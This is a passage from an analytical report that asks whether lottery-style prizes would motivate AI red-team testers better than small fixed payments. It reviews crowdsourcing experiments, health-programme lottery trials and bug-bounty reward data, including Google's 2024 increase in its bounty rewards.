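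Several features of the trial worked against the lottery. Fixed payments showed up in the app as soon as participants submitted valid data, while the lottery draws took place when the campaigns ended. Participants could also submit more than once to these four campaigns. Under the fixed payment, a second valid submission always earned another 25 cents, but Ngo and colleagues describe the lottery as giving participants equal chances. If so, a second entry gained nothing. The app also assigned payment schemes separately for each campaign, so most people had several to choose from, and someone with ten free minutes could do the 25-cent task and skip the lottery one. The lottery might have drawn more work from people who had no sure payment available.

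Ngo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the lottery and the fixed payment (p = 0.2), but four campaigns are too few for that to mean much. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the eight submission counts, four from each scheme, and calculates how unusual the ranking would be if the schemes were equally effective. Eight ranks can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. If all four fixed-payment counts had been higher than all four lottery counts, the p-value would have been 2/70, or 0.029. The next most lopsided ranking gives 4/70, or 0.057, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

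The test gives a p-value of 0.2 when one scheme comes out ahead in 13 of the 16 possible pairings. So the fixed payment probably attracted more submissions, but four campaigns were too few to confirm it. The comparison between the lottery and the equal shares also gave p = 0.2, with the lottery ahead.

Participation fell over the 20 days. The campaigns that opened on day 1 received an average of 13.55 submissions a day, those that opened on day 8 received 9.20, and the one that opened on day 14 received 5.16. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the novelty wore off and that they should have kept promoting the app. The rules may also explain part of the fall, because two of the three later campaigns accepted only one submission per person. Because these averages combine all four payment schemes, we can't tell from them whether people tired of the lottery sooner than of the fixed payment.

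### A choice between cash and a chance

A direct choice between cash and a lottery with stated odds removes most of these complications. In *You Get Who You Pay for*, Hsieh and Kocielnik (2016) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to think of unusual uses for a US quarter. Workers could choose 25 cents or a 1-in-100 chance of $25, and were told that the two had the same average value. Of the 83 who finished the job, 30 (36%) chose the lottery. One worker who chose the cash preferred "cash than chance for nothing".

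Academics chose differently. *Leaving Money on the Table* (Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov, 2025) asked 1,116 of them, mostly university teachers and PhD students, how they would like to be paid for a survey that took about seven minutes. Of these, 57% chose a 1-in-20 chance of a $100 electronic gift card, 25% chose a sure $5 card, and 18% declined to be paid.

| | Mechanical Turk workers | Academics |
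|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | $0.25 | $5 |
| Lottery | 1-in-100 chance of $25 | 1-in-20 chance of $100 |
| Cash value of the lottery under the weighting formula | $0.93 | $9.98 |
| Share choosing the lottery, among those who took payment | 36% | 69% |

According to the formula, both groups should have preferred the lottery, and the Mechanical Turk workers should have found it more tempting. The formula values the workers' lottery at nearly four times the sure payment and the academics' at twice the sure payment. The results came out the other way round, so something other than probability weighting must explain much of the difference between the two groups.

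Alston and colleagues' main suggestion is hassle. Claiming a gift card takes a few minutes of following links and choosing a shop, whether the card is worth $5 or $100. Someone who picks the sure payment always has to do this, while someone who picks the lottery has to do it only after winning. If the trouble of claiming is worth h dollars, the two options are worth on average

sure payment: 5 − h

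lottery: (100 − h)/20 = 5 − h/20

If people dislike claiming a reward as much as they dislike losing $2, the sure card is worth $3 to them and the lottery is worth $4.90 on average. People who mildly dislike risk could then choose the lottery without overestimating their chances of winning.

Age patterns offer some support for this. Barely 1% of the academics under 30 refused payment, compared with more than 40% of those in their fifties. Older people probably have more money and less patience for claiming small sums. Among those who accepted payment, about 65% of the under-30s chose the lottery, compared with 88% of those aged 70 and over. Earlier research found that people become more cautious about risk with age, so a growing taste for gambling probably doesn't explain why older academics chose the lottery more often.

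Nine months later, about a quarter of recipients had not redeemed their gift cards, including nine of the 36 people who had won $100. Redeeming a card takes a few minutes, which seems too little effort to explain giving up $100. Perhaps some of these academics barely cared about the money. If so, their choice of a lottery is weak evidence that a lottery would make them work.

The Mechanical Turk workers had more reason to want the cash. In that experiment, 61% of participants had incomes below $35,000 a year, and Mechanical Turk credits payments to workers' accounts, so they have to do little to collect the money.

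For AI testers, the time it takes to claim a payment could matter as much as the odds. Suppose each claim takes ten minutes and a tester values an hour at $12, so claiming uses $2 of their time. A 25-cent payment is then not worth claiming, but a 1-in-100 chance of $25 is still worth 23 cents on average, after subtracting the value of the time spent claiming. An organiser could achieve the same saving without a lottery by letting 25-cent payments build up and paying out at $25, which also works out at 23 cents per report for someone who files a hundred accepted reports. But a tester who stops after ten reports would get nothing under that scheme, while the lottery would have given them about a 10% chance of winning at least once.

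### Who comes for a lottery

In their second experiment, Hsieh and Kocielnik offered 817 workers a job thinking of unusual uses for a brick. They assigned each worker one deal at random, so workers decided whether to take the job rather than choosing between two payments. The deal was no payment, a fixed payment of 5 or 25 cents, a 1-in-100 lottery or a donation to charity. The lotteries and donations cost the same on average as the fixed payments.

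The fixed payments attracted the most people, followed by the lotteries and then the donations, which did worse than offering nothing. On Mechanical Turk the lottery brought in fewer people than cash did, whereas at the conference it seemed to bring in more, probably partly because the conference lottery was far more generous than the gift cards it replaced. The crowds also differed, since Mechanical Turk workers had come to earn money and conference visitors were having a day out.

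The job required five ideas, and workers could add up to five more for no extra reward. Those on the $25 lottery added about 1.2 times as many extra ideas as unpaid volunteers did, a difference that could be due to chance. Those paid 25 cents added only 0.63 times as many as the volunteers, so the lottery group added nearly twice as many extra ideas as the 25-cent group. Workers offered 5 cents or a $5 lottery did not clearly differ from the volunteers.

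The first experiment had a similar result. Workers who chose the lottery produced 6.5 ideas on average, compared with 5.7 for those who chose cash. Because workers picked their own reward, the difference could come from the kind of people who choose lotteries rather than from the lottery itself.

Hsieh and Kocielnik think the kind of person who takes the job is a large part of the explanation. They asked workers beforehand about their values, and those who cared more about independence and new experiences were more likely to work for the lottery. But these people were about equally drawn to the job when it paid nothing, probably because they liked thinking up ideas. A lottery may therefore keep the volunteers who would have come anyway, while small cash payments add people who want to do the minimum and be paid. The lottery would then suit an organiser who needs curious testers.

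In the first experiment, the people who chose the lottery had more original ideas and liked risk more. In the second, Hsieh and Kocielnik assigned the rewards at random, and the groups did not differ significantly in originality or attitude to risk. The difference in quantity is more dependable, but it appeared only at the higher level of pay.

This is the opposite of what happened in the scavenger hunt, where lottery players did less than those who received micro-payments. Differences in the rules explain at least part of the contradiction. In the scavenger hunt, solving more clues could earn more tickets or gift cards, so effort partly reflected how people felt about the reward. Extra ideas about bricks earned nothing under any scheme, so they reflected how much people liked the task. A red-teaming lottery with one ticket per valid report would work more like the scavenger hunt.

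Gender is a weak predictor of who will like a lottery. In the Spanish trial, women made 69% as many submissions under the lottery as under the fixed payment, and men made 49% as many, but four campaigns are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that difference. Neither Hsieh and Kocielnik nor Alston and colleagues found that men and women clearly differed in how often they chose the lottery over cash.

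### Large prizes, small prizes or none

The organiser of a lottery has to decide how to divide the prize pool. In theory, dislike of risk favours many small prizes, while probability weighting favours a few large ones. In *When Less Is More in Boosting Survey Response Rates*, Conn, Mo and Sellers (2019) tested this on applicants who had reached the final interview for Teach For India, a charity that places graduates in schools. These applicants resemble volunteer testers in one respect, having shown an interest in helping others.

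The survey took a median of 45 minutes, which is a long time to give without pay. The 1,780 people who opened the invitation were randomly shown one of five offers. All of them read an appeal that described their insights as valuable, and one group was offered no other incentive.

| Offer | Completed the survey | Cost per completed survey |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal only | 36.2% | $0 |
| Two $1,000 prizes | 36.4% | $15.15 |
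| Twenty $100 prizes | 33.0% | $17.54 |
| Two $1,000 and twenty $100 prizes | 35.4% | $32.79 |
| $5 to a charity of their choice | 39.5% | $5 |

None of the lotteries made a detectable difference. The best estimate is that the two $1,000 prizes produced less than one extra completed survey. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so a modest benefit is possible. But even at the top of that range, the prizes would have produced around 26 extra surveys, at more than $75 each. Conn and colleagues point out that the cost per extra survey would fall with a larger crowd.

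The two large prizes did slightly better than the twenty small ones, and adding the small prizes to the large ones doubled the budget without raising the completion rate. These differences could also be due to chance. Conn and colleagues suggest that small prizes can make winning a large one seem less likely, as when a competition to win a holiday also offers mugs and T-shirts. The three earlier survey trials they cite had conflicting results. Many small prizes worked better in one, a few large prizes worked better in another, and in the third, prize size made no difference when the odds stayed the same. An organiser therefore has little reason to expect much from changing the number or size of the prizes.

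The result for the appeal may be more useful for AI testing, since it suggests that people who already care about a cause may not need a lottery to give it 45 minutes. Conn and colleagues asked for only one survey, so their study doesn't show whether the same appeal would work a tenth time. Their participants were Indian professionals responding to an American university, and some may have doubted that a foreign prize was real.

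### Randomness as a reason to keep going

A lottery might also hold people's attention once they have started. Corgnet, Gächter and Hernán González (2020), in *Working Too Much for Too Little*, tested this by paying people to add up numbers for up to an hour. Participants could stop at any time and browse the internet instead, but couldn't then go back to work. Each correct sum earned one group 12 tokens and the other a random number of tokens from 1 to 23, which also averages 12.

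Each token was worth a cent for the first ten minutes, then far less. By the last ten minutes, a typical correct sum earned about a fortieth of a cent. People had almost no financial reason to continue at that point, but those on random rewards were about half as likely to quit as those on fixed ones. They did not enjoy the work more, and they reported more stress. Corgnet and colleagues call this work addiction. They suggest that tracking unpredictable rewards uses up attention, so people are slower to notice that the work no longer pays.

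These random rewards were very different from a lottery because every correct sum earned something, so the result may not mean that lottery prizes would keep testers searching. In further experiments in Spain, Corgnet and colleagues changed the pattern of rewards while keeping the average the same. They found that persistence depended on entropy, a measure of how hard the next reward is to predict, rather than on how widely the rewards varied.

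Payouts from a lottery with a rare prize vary widely but are easy to predict. In a 1-in-100 lottery, someone who always guesses "nothing" will be right 99% of the time. The entropy of that lottery is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip and about 4.5 bits for the rewards of 1 to 23 tokens. If entropy is what keeps people going, the proposed lottery should do very little to keep them searching, while a random payment of 1 to 49 cents for every accepted report would do far more and still average 25 cents. But it would bring back the small payments the lottery was supposed to replace, and it would keep testers working partly by making it harder for them to notice when they should stop.

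Another way to hold people's attention is to let them see their odds improve. Camilleri, Dankova and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing worker motivation using a reward scheme with probabilistic elements*, gave each worker a personal lottery with a moderate jackpot. Workers earned tickets by working, and anyone who collected all of them was certain to win. If there were 50 tickets, for example, a worker with ten would have a 20% chance of winning, and one with 40 would have an 80% chance. Across seven experiments with three kinds of task, workers were more motivated and performed better under this scheme than under others with the same average cost, including ones with no element of chance.

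Camilleri and colleagues credit people's optimism about their chances and their tendency to work harder as they near a goal. Also, unlike in a shared draw, new entrants don't reduce anyone's odds. But the organiser can't fix the budget in advance, because any number of workers could win. Compared with the schemes without chance, the lottery seemed to help less able workers in particular. That is encouraging for an organiser who wants beginners to stay, though some workers thought, at least at first, that it was unfair to reward effort by chance.

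The personal lottery depends on steady progress, which red-teaming rarely offers. If testers earned tickets only for valid reports, someone who found one failure a month would need more than four years to collect 50. Giving tickets for properly documented attempts would let testers see progress, but it would also reward attempts that find nothing.

### Quick tasks and long searches

Lotteries have had some of their clearest successes with acts that take seconds but that people might otherwise skip. For a month, passengers who bought tickets on board certain buses in an Italian city entered a draw for €500. According to *Ride Your Luck! A Field Experiment on Lottery-Based Incentives for Compliance*, those buses sold significantly more tickets than otherwise identical buses without the draw. Some AI testing is nearly as quick, since a user who has just received a dangerous or false answer could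 report it in a minute. A prize draw might persuade more users to do so.

Searching for unknown failures is very different from buying a bus ticket, because testers don't know whether there is anything to find. Players in the scavenger hunt knew that every clue had an answer somewhere in the same hall, but most of the lottery players still solved too few clues to earn a lottery ticket that way.

More submissions don't necessarily mean better ones either. Asia Research News' *How money or donations shape what we share about nature* describes a randomised trial with 830 users of a Japanese app for recording plants and animals. Financial rewards increased the number of posts, while donations brought in rarer species. The trial concerns money in general rather than lotteries, but finding a rare species is more like finding an undiscovered AI failure than reporting more graffiti is. An organiser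 who judged a lottery only by the number of reports could easily miss a fall in the number of useful ones.

A recurring draw can at least direct volunteers towards the data the organiser lacks. eBird, a database of bird sightings, sets its contributors a new challenge each month, such as noting whether a bird was carrying nesting material. According to Organikos' *The Luck of the Draw*, everyone who completes the challenge has a chance of winning binoculars. An AI company could run a similar draw for a different type of failure each month.

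Each month, eBird's volunteers also have to decide whether to work for the next draw after losing the last one. The experiments mostly left out this decision. Rula and colleagues held their draw at the end of the day, Ngo and colleagues held theirs when the campaigns closed, and the survey-takers and Mechanical Turk workers had one chance each.

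## Experiments lasting months: lotteries for repeated effort in health programmes

The crowd trials ended before anyone had lost many draws in a row. Health researchers have run longer lottery trials, usually of three months to a year, offering random prizes for taking pills, losing weight or staying off drugs.

### How the health lotteries work

Many of these schemes hold a draw for every participant every day. In *Financial Incentive–Based Approaches for Weight Loss* (Volpp, John and colleagues, 2008), each participant chose a two-digit number, and a number was drawn daily. Matching one digit won $10 (about a 1-in-5 chance), and matching both won $100 (a 1-in-100 chance). The lottery was worth about $3 a day on average, but participants could win only if they had phoned in a weight at or below that day's target. A text message the same day told them what they had won. Those who had missed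 the target learned what they would have won.

Volpp and colleagues chose these features because even small rewards can motivate people if they arrive quickly, and the rare $100 prize gave participants something to hope for between the $10 wins. They included the message about missed winnings to make people anticipate the regret of missing out.

Addiction clinics often let patients draw a paper slip from a bowl when they give a drug-free urine sample. According to *Setting people up for success and then failure*, a paper on clinic staff's experience of such schemes, a standard bowl holds 500 slips. About half carry a message such as "good job" and no prize. Most of the others are worth $1, a few are worth $20, and one is worth $100.

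Long losing streaks are rare with these odds. The table compares them with the 1-in-100 draw proposed for testers, assuming that patients meet their target every time.

| Scheme | Chance of a win each time | No win after 10 times | No win after 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl of slips, one slip each time | about 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| Daily health lottery | 19% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1-in-100 draw, valid report every evening | 1% | 90% | 74% |
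| 1-in-100 draw, valid report one evening in five | 0.2% | 98% | 94% |

An organiser with the same budget could match the daily lottery's odds only by shrinking the prizes. At an average of 25 cents per report, the $10 and $100 prizes would become about 89 cents and $8.93. To avoid sending many tiny payments, the organiser could announce wins immediately and pay them together later, as the health researchers did.

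### Early success and a weaker second result

The weight-loss trial lasted 16 weeks and had 57 participants, nearly all of them men, in three groups of 19. The lottery group lost 5.9 kg on average, compared with 1.8 kg for a group that only had monthly weigh-ins. Ten people in the lottery group and two in the weigh-in group reached the target of losing 7.3 kg. A third group, whose members staked their own money on losing weight, lost 6.4 kg on average.

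Lottery participants who finished the trial phoned in their weight on 97% of days, an encouraging result for sustaining participation. But the weigh-in group had no daily calls or messages, so the trial couldn't separate the effect of the prizes from the effect of daily attention. Volpp and colleagues acknowledged this, though they thought feedback alone was unlikely to produce much weight loss.

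A lottery for taking medicine looked even more effective at first. In *A test of financial incentives to improve warfarin adherence*, Volpp, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) ran two pilots with ten patients each, lasting about three months. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too little leaves patients at risk of a stroke and too much can cause bleeding. Patients could win each day's draw only if an electronic pillbox recorded that they had opened the right compartment. The first pilot offered a 2-in-5 chance of $10 and a 1-in-100 chance of $100, for an expected value of $5 a day. The second halved the chance of $10, lowering the expected value to $3 a day.

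Patients took about 2% of their doses incorrectly in both pilots, compared with 22% in an earlier study of patients at the same clinic. However, neither pilot had a control group, and the pillbox also chimed every day to remind patients.

*Randomized trial of lottery-based incentives to improve warfarin adherence* (2012) found a much smaller effect among 100 patients. With a daily lottery, 23.0% of blood tests were outside the target range, compared with 25.9% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the lottery seemed to help patients whose first test showed too little of the drug's effect, often a sign of missed doses. Their odds of an out-of-range test were 61% lower than those of similar patients without the lottery. The researchers had planned in advance to look at this subgroup, which makes the result more credible. If testers respond the same way, a lottery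 might help those whose effort is falling but add little for those who already search regularly.

### Random prizes compared with sure payments

Yancy, Shaw and colleagues (2018) ran the most useful comparison for this proposal in *Financial incentive strategies for maintenance of weight loss*. They recruited 191 people who had recently lost weight in a commercial programme and asked them to weigh themselves daily for six months. All three groups received a daily text message about their progress. One group also earned a guaranteed $2.80 for each day at or below their goal weight, another had a daily lottery worth $2.80 on average, and the third received only the messages.

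| | Lottery | Sure payment | Messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight change after 6 months | −3.0 kg | −2.8 kg | −1.4 kg |
| Kept the weight off at 6 months | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Kept the weight off at 12 months, 6 months after payments ended | 66% | 62% | 59% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The lottery and sure-payment groups differed by 0.2 kg after six months, with a margin of error of a little under 2 kg either way.

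Under the probability-weighting formula, this lottery should have felt worth about $5.80 a day, roughly twice the sure payment. The trial doesn't rule that out, because doubling a payment may not change people's weight very much. Volpp and colleagues cite a three-month trial that offered people either $7 or $14 for each percentage point of weight they lost. The $14 group lost only about 0.8 kg more than the $7 group. An effect of that size would fit within Yancy and colleagues' margin of error.

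The records of daily weighing are a better measure of persistence, since anyone with a scale can weigh themselves whether or not they have lost weight. Participants did so on about 90% of days in the first week and 65% in week 26, when the payments ended. Yancy and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in this decline. People in the lottery group won $10 about 14 times each on average, but they didn't clearly keep weighing themselves for longer than people who received no money.

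A smaller study, *Financial Incentives for Adherence to Hepatitis C Virus Clinical Care and Treatment*, also found little difference between lottery prizes and fixed payments. Patients with a history of substance abuse received one or the other during 12 weeks of treatment, and adherence, dropout and cost were similar in both groups. Patients took over 90% of their doses on average, so neither scheme had much room to outperform the other.

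Prize draws have a stronger record in addiction treatment, at least when the alternative is no reward. *Effects of lower cost incentives on stimulant abstinence* (Peirce, Petry and colleagues, 2006) reports a study of 388 patients taking methadone, a substitute for heroin and similar drugs. Adding prize draws to their usual care roughly doubled the odds of a drug-free sample. But a review, *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction* (2017), includes a 16-week trial in which 202 people could earn a growing number of draws for drug-free samples, and the draws made no significant difference to opioid use.

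*Standard magnitude prize reinforcers can be as efficacious as larger magnitude reinforcers* (2015) compared prize draws with vouchers, which patients exchange for goods. For 12 weeks, 240 cocaine-dependent methadone patients received usual care, either alone or with one of three rewards: prize draws worth about $300 on average, prize draws worth about $900 on average, or vouchers worth up to about $900. At least 55% of patients in each reward group stayed off cocaine for a week or more, compared with 35% of those who received usual care alone. The three rewards worked about equally well.

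The $300 in prizes may have worked as well as $900 in vouchers because the extra money was unnecessary, rather than because the prizes were drawn by chance. $900 in prizes did no better than $300 in prizes, and no group received $300 in vouchers to test this. When prizes and vouchers were both worth about $900, the draws had no detectable advantage. *Barriers to implementing contingency management at a methadone treatment clinic* (2025), a study in Tanzania, cites research that found prizes more cost-effective than vouchers, but the same doubt applies to such wider claims. An organiser needs to know whether a scheme is cheaper because it uses chance or because it pays out less.

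### Random prizes compared with reminders

A daily lottery also reminds people every day to do the task. *A randomized trial of lottery-based incentives and reminders to improve warfarin adherence* (2016) tried to separate the effect of the lottery from that of the reminder by giving 270 patients a lottery, a daily reminder, both or neither. Only the group with reminders alone did significantly better than the group with neither, with 36% lower odds of an out-of-range blood test. The group with both did not clearly improve, which would be odd if reminders worked as well as that figure suggests. The groups were small, and the three treatments did not differ significantly from one another, so the trial doesn't establish that reminders work better than lotteries.

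The lottery alone improved recorded pill-taking. Patients in that group took 12.1% of doses incorrectly, compared with 23.7% in the group with neither. But their blood tests did not clearly improve, and changes in recorded pill-taking were unrelated to changes in the tests. Red-teamers who receive tickets for logged searches could similarly log more searches without finding more failures.

*Effect of Escalating Financial Incentive Rewards on Maintenance of Weight Loss* reports a trial with 258 adults. A lottery with escalating rewards for daily weighing got people to weigh themselves more often for a while, but it did not help them keep off significantly more weight.

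The would-have-won messages may have had more effect than the prizes. *Modeling lottery incentives for daily adherence* (Humphrey, Small and colleagues, 2019) examined what people did after each draw in two trials of heart and cholesterol medicines, each lasting a year. It compared winners with similar people who had taken their pills but not won. Among people who had skipped their pills, it compared those who learned that they had missed a prize with those whose number hadn't come up.

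In the cholesterol trial, winning a small prize had no clear effect, but learning they had missed one made people slightly more likely to take their pills over the following days. After winning or missing a large prize, people took their pills on about 0.4 more of the next ten days. In the heart trial, where people already took their medicine on 92.5% of days, the draws had little or no effect.

Humphrey and colleagues interpret the stronger response to missed prizes as regret, but the message also told people that they had skipped their medicine, so they could have been responding to the reminder. The effects were small throughout the year but not much weaker in the second half than in the first, which is some evidence that people keep paying attention to a lottery beyond the first few months.

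### When the prizes stop

Most of the benefits faded after the rewards ended. In the first warfarin pilot, the share of blood tests outside the target range fell from 35% to 12% during the lottery, then rose to 42%. In the second, it fell from 65% to 40%, then returned close to its starting level. Volpp and colleagues concluded that the lottery would probably have to run longer.

People in the weight-loss lottery had regained about a third of the lost weight by the seventh month, three months after the prizes ended. They were still 4.2 kg lighter than at the start, compared with 2.0 kg for the weigh-in group, but the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. In the comparison of prizes and vouchers for cocaine users, the rewards delayed relapse during the 12 weeks after they stopped, but had no significant effect by the 12-month follow-up.

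When the payments ended in Yancy and colleagues' trial, paid participants were weighing themselves on 65% of days. Six months later, they were doing so on 30%. The decline was similar in the unpaid group, which had lost only its daily messages. An organiser who wants testers to stay for a year should therefore expect to run the draws and send the messages for the whole year.

### Why searching for failures is different

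Patients have their own reasons to do what the lottery rewards. Participants in the first weight-loss trial rated the importance of controlling their weight at 9.2 out of 10, and those in Yancy and colleagues' trial had already lost 11.4 kg on average. A tester may enjoy the search or care about safety, but finding a failure doesn't improve their health. Because testers have fewer other reasons to continue, prizes could matter more to them, but they could also leave sooner when they don't win.

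Patients who take their pill always qualify for the draw, and people trying to lose weight can at least see whether they are getting closer to their target. A tester who finds nothing all evening cannot tell whether they came close to finding a failure.

This could make the would-have-won message annoying rather than encouraging. A patient who hears that they would have won $10 had they taken their pill knows what to do tomorrow, but a tester who hears that they would have won $10 had they found a failure learns nothing about how to find one. The tester would also hear the message often. With the daily lottery's odds and a valid report one evening in five, they would miss four prizes for every one they won, whereas people in the heart-medicine trial won nearly eleven for every one they missed. Yancy and colleagues warned that frequent feedback might frustrate people who weren't meeting their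 goals, even with a goal as visible as body weight.

The health lotteries also had fixed odds, so one patient's success did not reduce another's chance of winning. A company with a fixed prize pool could copy this only by limiting the number of tickets or testers.

The weight-loss trial's "fresh start", as Volpp and colleagues called it, would transfer more easily. Participants who missed a monthly target got new daily targets that they could reach without crash dieting, which was meant to stop them from dropping out after a bad month. Similarly, if each month's draw counted only that month's tickets, a tester who found nothing in March could begin April level with everyone else. Bugcrowd instead carried losing entries forward.

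Telling testers who missed a prize that they would have won it would also make more sense if they earned tickets for documented attacks, successful or not, because they could have done that work. But someone would have to check that the attacks were serious attempts, and the second warfarin trial is a reason to do so.

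## Bug-bounty records: how security researchers respond to money and luck

Software-security researchers are a closer match for AI testers than the patients in the health trials, because searching for flaws doesn't guarantee them a chance at a reward, whereas patients who took their pill always got into the draw. No company appears to have replaced bounties with random prizes. But Google has tripled some of its bounties, and several programmes stopped paying in 2026, so their records give some idea of how much searching depends on money.

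### How a bounty resembles a lottery

A researcher who spends a week on a bounty programme may be looking for a flaw that doesn't exist. If it does exist, they may miss it, or someone else may report it first. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) say that the link between effort and pay is partly random for these reasons, and that it differs greatly between researchers because their skill varies so much. The Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded programme for open-source software, has a typical rule that only the first person to report a flaw can collect the reward (HackerOne, 2026).

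Economists model this race much like the Tullock contest. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) uses a version in which a researcher's chance of reaching a severe bug first depends on their effort relative to everyone else's, including criminals who want to exploit it. The paper also cites research showing that more people took up bug hunting during the COVID-19 pandemic and that the number of duplicate reports grew disproportionately. That lowered the expected reward for valid work, just as extra tickets lower the value of each ticket in a fixed-prize lottery.

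Researchers can improve their chances of a bounty, though, by learning a new technique or choosing a target that others have neglected. A lottery for valid reports would keep the gamble they already face and add a draw in which skill can earn them more tickets but can't affect which ticket wins.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Google barely changed the rewards in its main bug-bounty programme between 2013 and July 2024. It then raised the maximum for the most sensitive targets, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least important targets stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues at Google analysed the 957 distinct bugs that 487 outside researchers reported from January 2023 to December 2024.

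In the six months after the increase, Google received about 13 more bugs a month than before, a rise of roughly 37%. Wang and colleagues calculated the elasticity, which is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 0.2 means doubling the average reward goes with 20% more bugs.

| Type of bug | Change in bugs per month | Elasticity |
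|---|---|---|
| All bugs | up 13 (37%) | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | up 5.6 | about 0.25 |
| High merit (reports that reviewers marked as exceptional) | from 1.5 to 5.7 | above 1 |
| Tier 0 | from 0.3 to 3.3 | 7.24 |

The total number of bugs rose by 37%, which at an elasticity of 0.206 implies that the average reward grew by about 180% and Google's total bill for these bugs nearly quadrupled. But the bugs were also better, with tier 0 bugs going from about 1% of the total to about 7%.

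The elasticity for Tier 0 is very imprecise. It rests on about six bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after, and its margin of error runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Google also redrew the categories in its reward table in July 2024, which may have affected how reviewers classified some bugs.

Wang and colleagues did not firmly prove that the higher rewards caused the rise in the total. They fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then tested for a jump at that point. They estimated a jump of 13 bugs a month, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6. The test may have missed a real effect, because a researcher who starts searching harder in July may find nothing until October. Tier 0 bugs clearly jumped, by about two a month. High-merit reports showed no clear jump in July but rose faster afterwards.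 Severe bugs rose on average, but neither the jump nor the change in trend was distinguishable from chance.

In October 2024 Google moved its Cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards, and the announcement itself may have attracted researchers and raised the total. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the total before the split, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained. This check is still imperfect, because in December Google offered a large grant to a few of its top researchers, which drew them away from ordinary bug hunting outside Cloud.

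Two Google programmes that kept their old rewards served as a comparison. One covers the abuse of Google's products and the other its open-source software, and together they received 367 bugs from 199 researchers. The number of bugs per month rose by about 11%, which could easily be chance. The average payment per bug rose by 76%, even though the posted rewards hadn't changed. With only about 15 bugs a month, a few large payouts can change the average a lot, which is another reason not to rely on the exact elasticities.

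### Veterans and newcomers

After rewards rose, the number of people who submitted their first report each month stayed about the same, and most of them never found a bug. But newcomers found a larger share of the bugs than in earlier six-month periods, because a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues checked that the increase wasn't due to just one person. They couldn't tell whether these productive newcomers were more skilled, worked longer hours or had switched from another company's programme.

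Veterans, meaning anyone who had submitted a report before the increase, found fewer bugs overall after it, which is normal because some veterans always leave. But they found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, so the new rewards seem to have redirected those who stayed toward these bugs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that two groups of researchers report bugs to Google. Most come across a bug while doing something else. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more than that has little effect. A smaller group hunts for bugs as a serious source of income and chooses where to look based on the rewards. A small lottery might be enough for people who come across failures by chance, especially if reporting is easy, but it would give the professionals little reason to take part.

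The data up to September 2025 are harder to interpret. The total kept growing and more newcomers arrived, possibly because news of the rewards had spread or AI tools had made bug hunting easier. Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones. By then the comparison was unreliable because Google had added AI products to one of the unchanged programmes.

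After Google increased its rewards, the largest was about 500 times the smallest, and researchers found more of the bugs that paid best. A lottery with one ticket per valid report would presumably lead these researchers to look for trivial failures instead. Weighting tickets by severity would help, but HackenProof's points scale, which counts a critical flaw as about three medium ones, is much flatter than Google's rewards.

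The increase does not show that researchers are drawn to long shots, even though Tier 0 bugs are rare and now pay up to $101,010. It also raised the average return on hunting for those bugs, so someone who judged the odds perfectly would have responded too. To test the lottery, Google would have had to offer some researchers a sure reward and others a random one with the same average value. It would also have had to use much smaller sums, because the average Tier 0 reward was already above $7,000 before the increase, and people may treat a 25-cent payment differently.

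### What researchers earn and why they search

Bounty income is very uneven. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues surveyed 159 bug hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023). Of the 115 who reported their yearly bounty income, 12 made at least $75,000 and 33 made less than $1,000.

| Yearly income from bounties | Hunters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 33 | 29% |
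| $1,000 to about $30,000 | 57 | 50% |
| About $30,000 to $75,000 | 13 | 11% |
| $75,000 or more | 12 | 10% |

The typical person who tries bug hunting probably earns less than this, because Akgul and colleagues recruited mostly among hunters who already had a published bug report. More than half of these hunters spent under ten hours a week on it. In the first ten years of Google's programmes, 2,022 researchers shared about $29.4 million, according to Security Magazine. The average was about $14,500 each, but this doesn't show how many of them earned one small reward and left.

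Akgul and colleagues asked the hunters to rate the benefits of bounties, then used the ratings to give each benefit a score. The estimated chance that a hunter would rank money above learning, for example, is money's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140, reputation 0.048, and merchandise and other non-cash rewards 0.013. By this estimate, hunters would rank money above learning only 53% of the time, but above reputation 80% of the time and above non-cash rewards 94% of the time. A lottery for these hunters should therefore offer cash rather than gadgets or T-shirts.

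The survey also gives some support to the administrative case for a lottery. Hunters rated easy payment as the most useful feature of a bounty platform, ahead of easy reporting, and a lottery would mean far fewer payments to claim. But it would also make their income less predictable, and several already found the unpredictability hard. One hunter described "days or even weeks where I don't find any single bug". Four of the 24 people whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed kept a full-time job for financial stability, and five said the uncertainty kept them from hunting full time.

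Three interviewees didn't expect to find a critical bug, so they chose programmes mainly by the rewards for minor and medium ones. Another three specialised in severe bugs and cared mostly about the large rewards. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that not everyone who searches for flaws enjoys a gamble. Seven interviewees wanted pay to reflect their effort, which a lottery does only on average.

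There is little evidence about how long hunters stay with one programme. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare this before and after the reward increase, but their data did not cover a long enough period afterwards. The hunters in their dataset found an average of about two bugs each in two years, so few can have been finding bugs regularly. Akgul and colleagues write that older programmes struggle to keep their hunters. Half of their interviewees preferred newer programmes, usually because they expected more undiscovered bugs. Six preferred older ones, in some cases because the staff had more experience of handling reports.

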